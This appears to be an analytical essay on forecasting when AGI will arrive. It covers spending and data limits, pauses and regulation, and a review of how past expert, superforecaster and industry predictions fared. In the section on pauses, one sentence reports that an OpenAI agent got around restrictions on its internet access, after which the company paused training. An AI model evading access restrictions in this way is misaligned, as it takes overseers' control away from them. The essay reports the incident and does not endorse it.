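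Researchers at AI companies tend to take explosive growth more seriously than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found this divide in 25 interviews in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were at universities. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also chose to work where people expect rapid progress.

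The interviews are a poor guide to how common each opinion is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement". The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that leads to exponential growth. AI abilities already grow exponentially by some measures, so a participant could think an intelligence explosion possible without expecting progress to speed up.

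### What cannot keep growing

The case for a slowdown is that much recent progress has come from increases in spending that can't continue at the same rate. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that growth rate, their spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2030 and exceed the present size of the world economy by 2035. Spending growth must therefore slow within about a decade, and probably much sooner, because investors must expect to get their money back. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue.

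Limited electricity and local opposition could slow construction before the money runs out. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist, which counted at least 20 American data center projects canceled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That $85 billion is about 12% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have not yet reduced total spending much.

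Data limits progress less evenly across fields. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, but less easily in fields such as biology, so a shortage of data could delay AGI even if it hardly slowed AI research.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. Better algorithms might make up for slower growth in computation, but only partly if many algorithmic gains appear just at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms stop helping altogether once computation stops growing. But they add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to larger models because they expected models to keep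 growing. If computation stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work with the computation available.

AI could also pay for its own expansion, as it does in Davidson's 2023 model. This could postpone the financial limit by several years, although building a data center takes much longer than changing a program. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Its finding doesn't rule out a slowdown that begins in 2028 or 2030.

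In the 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly AI forecasters at Epoch AI, told Patel they expected AGI in 2045 or later. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. If AI also depends on many such changes, automating the work inside AI companies will not by itself bring AGI quickly. Both still expected AI to cause explosive economic growth eventually.

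### Why many forecasts have an early peak and a long tail

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute an 8% chance of being the one that is enough for AGI, and gives the remaining 20% to AGI needing more or never coming. She expects effective compute to grow by one order of magnitude a year through 2030 and then more slowly.

| Period | Orders of magnitude per year | Chance that AGI arrives in a given year | Total by the end of the period |
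|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 1 | 8% | 32% |
| 2031–2035 | 0.5 | 4% | 52% |
| 2036–2049 | 0.25 | 2% | 80% |

Her median is mid-2035, but it would be early 2033 if growth never slowed. The slowdown has a much larger effect on later dates, moving the year by which she is 75% confident AGI will have arrived from 2036 to 2047. If AI also speeds up research in the late 2020s, before money becomes scarce, the yearly chance of AGI rises before it falls, peaking around 2030.

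A forecaster who gives a high chance of AGI by 2030 can therefore reasonably become more pessimistic if 2030 passes without it, because the years of fastest growth will be over. The shape of the forecast depends on the slowdown, however. Someone who expects automated research to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips has no reason to expect a long tail, while someone who expects spending to falter in 2027 should make the peak earlier and smaller.

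### Pauses, regulation and conflict

Technical limits are not the only things that could slow progress. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030 if nobody intervenes. She also sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will halt all advanced AI development from 2028 to 2032. Her overall chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

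A pause in AI development could delay AGI by less than the length of the pause. If factories keep making chips in the meantime, developers will have more computation when they resume. A war that stopped chip production would delay AGI by longer than the stoppage, because companies would have to rebuild their supply before they could return to the old pace.

The pauses of 2026 were much smaller than the one in the example. OpenAI announced in August that it had halted part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, it paused training of its most capable models again after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause at one company delays the first AGI only if that company would have built it first, or if its rivals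 pause too.

An industry-wide slowdown has more support than it did a year ago. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* noted that any market leader might want competitors to stop catching up, but described Anthropic's leaders as sincere. In September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Anthropic's progress was speeding up at the time, so his call is weak evidence that development will slow.

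Regulation could also slow AI without banning anything. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue, and therefore the money available for more computation.

Forecasts differ in which of these possibilities they allow for. Lifland and colleagues and Sentinel assume no deliberate slowdown, while the researchers' date for HLMI assumes no major war but may allow for ordinary regulation. Metaculus users and the LEAP panel have to allow for all of these, so their later dates reflect politics as well as technology.

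## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Nobody can score the AGI forecasts published in 2026 yet, because none of the predicted dates has passed. But some older predictions of human-level AI have failed, and forecasts of narrower outcomes, such as test scores and revenue, can often be checked within a few years. Both kinds of forecast show errors that today's forecasters may be repeating.

### Predictions made between 1950 and 2012

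Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the 95 as expert predictions, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing.

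That conclusion depended on a misread spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how someone reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then reclassified the predictions by the predictor's field.

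| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The AGI researchers' earlier dates may reflect selection, as with the safety leaders polled in February 2026. Every group except "others" still favored dates about 20 years away.

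It can be reasonable to keep predicting that AGI is about 20 years away, so this preference doesn't prove that the predictors knew nothing. If AGI had a 3.4% chance of arriving every year, the median wait would always be 20 years, and there would have been an 18% chance of no AGI between 1960 and 2010. A less flattering explanation is that a date 20 years away is close enough to make the work seem important but too distant to embarrass the predictor during her career. Armstrong and Sotala also note that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict AGI get no such feedback.

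### How the survey milestones resolved

The AI Impacts surveys can be partly checked because they also include forecasts for specific tasks. In 2023, Scott Alexander graded 32 tasks from the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six that AI achieved before the surveyed researchers' median date and six that were late, although his table contains at least seven late ones. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, a forecast he graded as exactly right.

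The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much worse. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than forecast and none later, and the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. AI had already done some of them before the survey. A program beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for this was 2027. The researchers might have suspected that questions about such tasks were trick questions, so Alexander looked separately at five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

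The score of nine to zero exaggerates the bias, however. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could have been late when Alexander graded it. People who grade forecasts before they are due will find too many slow ones, because an early event immediately shows that a forecast was too slow, while a forecast that is too fast can't fail until its date has passed. Even so, the errors on ChatGPT's five tasks were large.

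Some of the grades of "late" are doubtful too, because Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, but perhaps no leading lab had tried.

Alexander suspects that researchers give a standard wait for anything that sounds moderately hard, whatever year they are asked. If so, the 2016 researchers may have been right partly by luck. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept giving the same wait, and not at all if they had kept giving the same date. The explanation fits forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) less well, since the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

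The largest apparent error is in mathematics. Todd reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, but mathematicians have not yet validated the solution. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. If either result holds up, the researchers' date was about 28 years too late, though people may disagree about whether a proof with a human co-author counts.

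### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that had since resolved. For four AI tests, it reports the probability each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred.

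| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four results favors the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of only two to four. The four combined probably favor it by little more than that, because better language models raise all the scores together. If the results were independent, they would favor it by about 65 to 1.

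But the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters across all 38 questions. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts may simply have expected faster progress in every technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

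Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat the rule either. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-changing quantities.

Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. The institute did not test AGI dates in the same way, but the result suggests that a good short-term record is little help in deciding whose AGI forecasts to trust. A closer test of AGI dates will be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

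### Recent questions and Todd's scoring

LEAP has since underestimated AI as well. In April 2026, when the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long the horizon would be by the end of the year. The superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours implied a doubling every 209 days, almost exactly METR's long-run trend, although recent data had suggested a doubling time of about four months. The panel seems to have assumed that the faster growth would not last. In May, METR measured a horizon that already exceeded the public's forecast of three hours.

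Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared a range of forecasts with events in October 2026.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Well below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
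| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| Annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading companies | $100 billion for those two by July 2026 |
| Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

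He has a stake in the conclusion that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow, because it makes an article he published in March 2025 look better. He argued there that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He reports his own errors, but in both of his clear misses he expected slower progress than occurred, so admitting them supports his case.

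Todd's choice of questions matters more. Three of the six rows in his table concern benchmarks or time horizons, and four have end dates that had not arrived when he wrote. As with Alexander's grades, a forecast for December 2026 could already have proved too low by October, but not too high. Todd admits that his own revenue forecast may turn out too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

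Other forecasters did better on some of the same subjects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that survey respondents predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. They underestimated the scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points, and on OSWorld, a test of computer use, by about 13. These forecasts still lean toward underestimation, but much less than Todd's examples do.

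AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, but Todd points out that it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was already around $65 billion.

### Optimistic predictions that failed

AI's promoters look much worse in lists of famous predictions than in Todd's scoring. When asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, Elon Musk answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). Nothing widely accepted as AGI had arrived by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records his later prediction that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and, if not, "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026.

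Dario Amodei's prediction about programming is harder to grade. In March 2025 he said, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." *2025 in AI predictions* grades this "False in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure, but a reader disputed its interpretation of Amodei. Intelligibberish, an anonymous site, reports in *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) that he later narrowed the claim to Anthropic's own code. The prediction clearly failed for the world's code. Whether it came true inside Anthropic depends on the measure, since AI can write most of the lines while engineers still decide what to build and check the result.

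Company leaders also tend to postpone their dates. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* noticed that Amodei had forecast something like AGI in two to three years, and was giving the same forecast 20 months later. His company, Anthropic, has since committed to a date. In a March 2025 statement quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, it said it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", so judging the forecast will require agreement on how many disciplines are enough.

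The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success and four failures among the five predictions it had settled by September 2026. The failures include Musk's and Amodei's predictions and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that "People should stop training radiologists now". Hinton thought deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. However, the Ledger graded him on whether AI displaced radiologists, not on whether it read scans better than they did. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

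The Ledger deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about how accurate ordinary forecasters are. A similar list of predictions by confident skeptics would also include failures. For example, according to Todd, Gary Marcus called Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

### Why benchmark errors may not carry over to AGI

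Forecasters have underestimated test scores more consistently than other signs of progress. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, numbers of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Most definitions of AGI require broad ability at real work, which benchmarks measure only indirectly. Developers can train for a known test, and their internal data, cited by Naam, suggest much slower progress on ordinary work.

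Measuring forecast errors in percentage points can also make a small error in timing look large. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first and then quickly. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, so a forecaster who predicted the right curve but placed it nine months too late would have been wrong by 54 percentage points. An error of nine months would hardly matter in a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050.

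Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind, which is a large amount of known work, and insight, which is a new idea. People can often predict how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. If benchmarks have improved mainly through more computation and training, while AGI needs a discovery, even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark results would not help anyone predict when that discovery will happen.

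The benchmark errors are still relevant. Many people who gave late dates for AGI also wrongly thought AI was far from research mathematics. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which a developer can't raise simply by training for a test. Cotra and Davidson underestimated algorithmic progress in their compute models, which directly affects AGI dates.

### How far to adjust

A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now. The HLMI date moved earlier in every new round of the AI Impacts survey, which suggests that researchers adjusted too slowly. But there have been only three revisions, and the first moved the date by just one year. Metaculus users and Daniel Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, so always expecting earlier dates would have misled them for much of that time.

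How much to adjust a forecast depends on what caused the error. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028 and AGI to arrive 19 years later. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months instead of every 209 days, AI reaches the eight-hour milestone in early 2027. Correcting only that date moves their AGI forecast from 2047 to about 2046. If all later progress is also 1.7 times as fast as they expected, AGI arrives around 2038. The resolved questions support the first correction much better than the second, because they mostly concern software and mathematics.

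Widening a forecast often makes more sense than moving it. The researchers surveyed in 2022 gave ranges that excluded most of the early results, so their ranges were too narrow and their dates too late. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, thought the same was probably true of readers who had given him 90% intervals for AI developments in 2027 and 2030. A forecaster who widens a range should give more probability to early dates without dropping the late ones.

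The same reasoning applies to forecasts of AGI in 2027. Zvi argues in *AI #194* that if AGI doesn't arrive that year, forecasters who gave it a real chance should lose some credibility, but not all of it. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance in 2027, another gives it 5%, and a listener trusts them equally. The listener's trust in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 34% if the year passes without AGI, and rise to 91% if AGI arrives.
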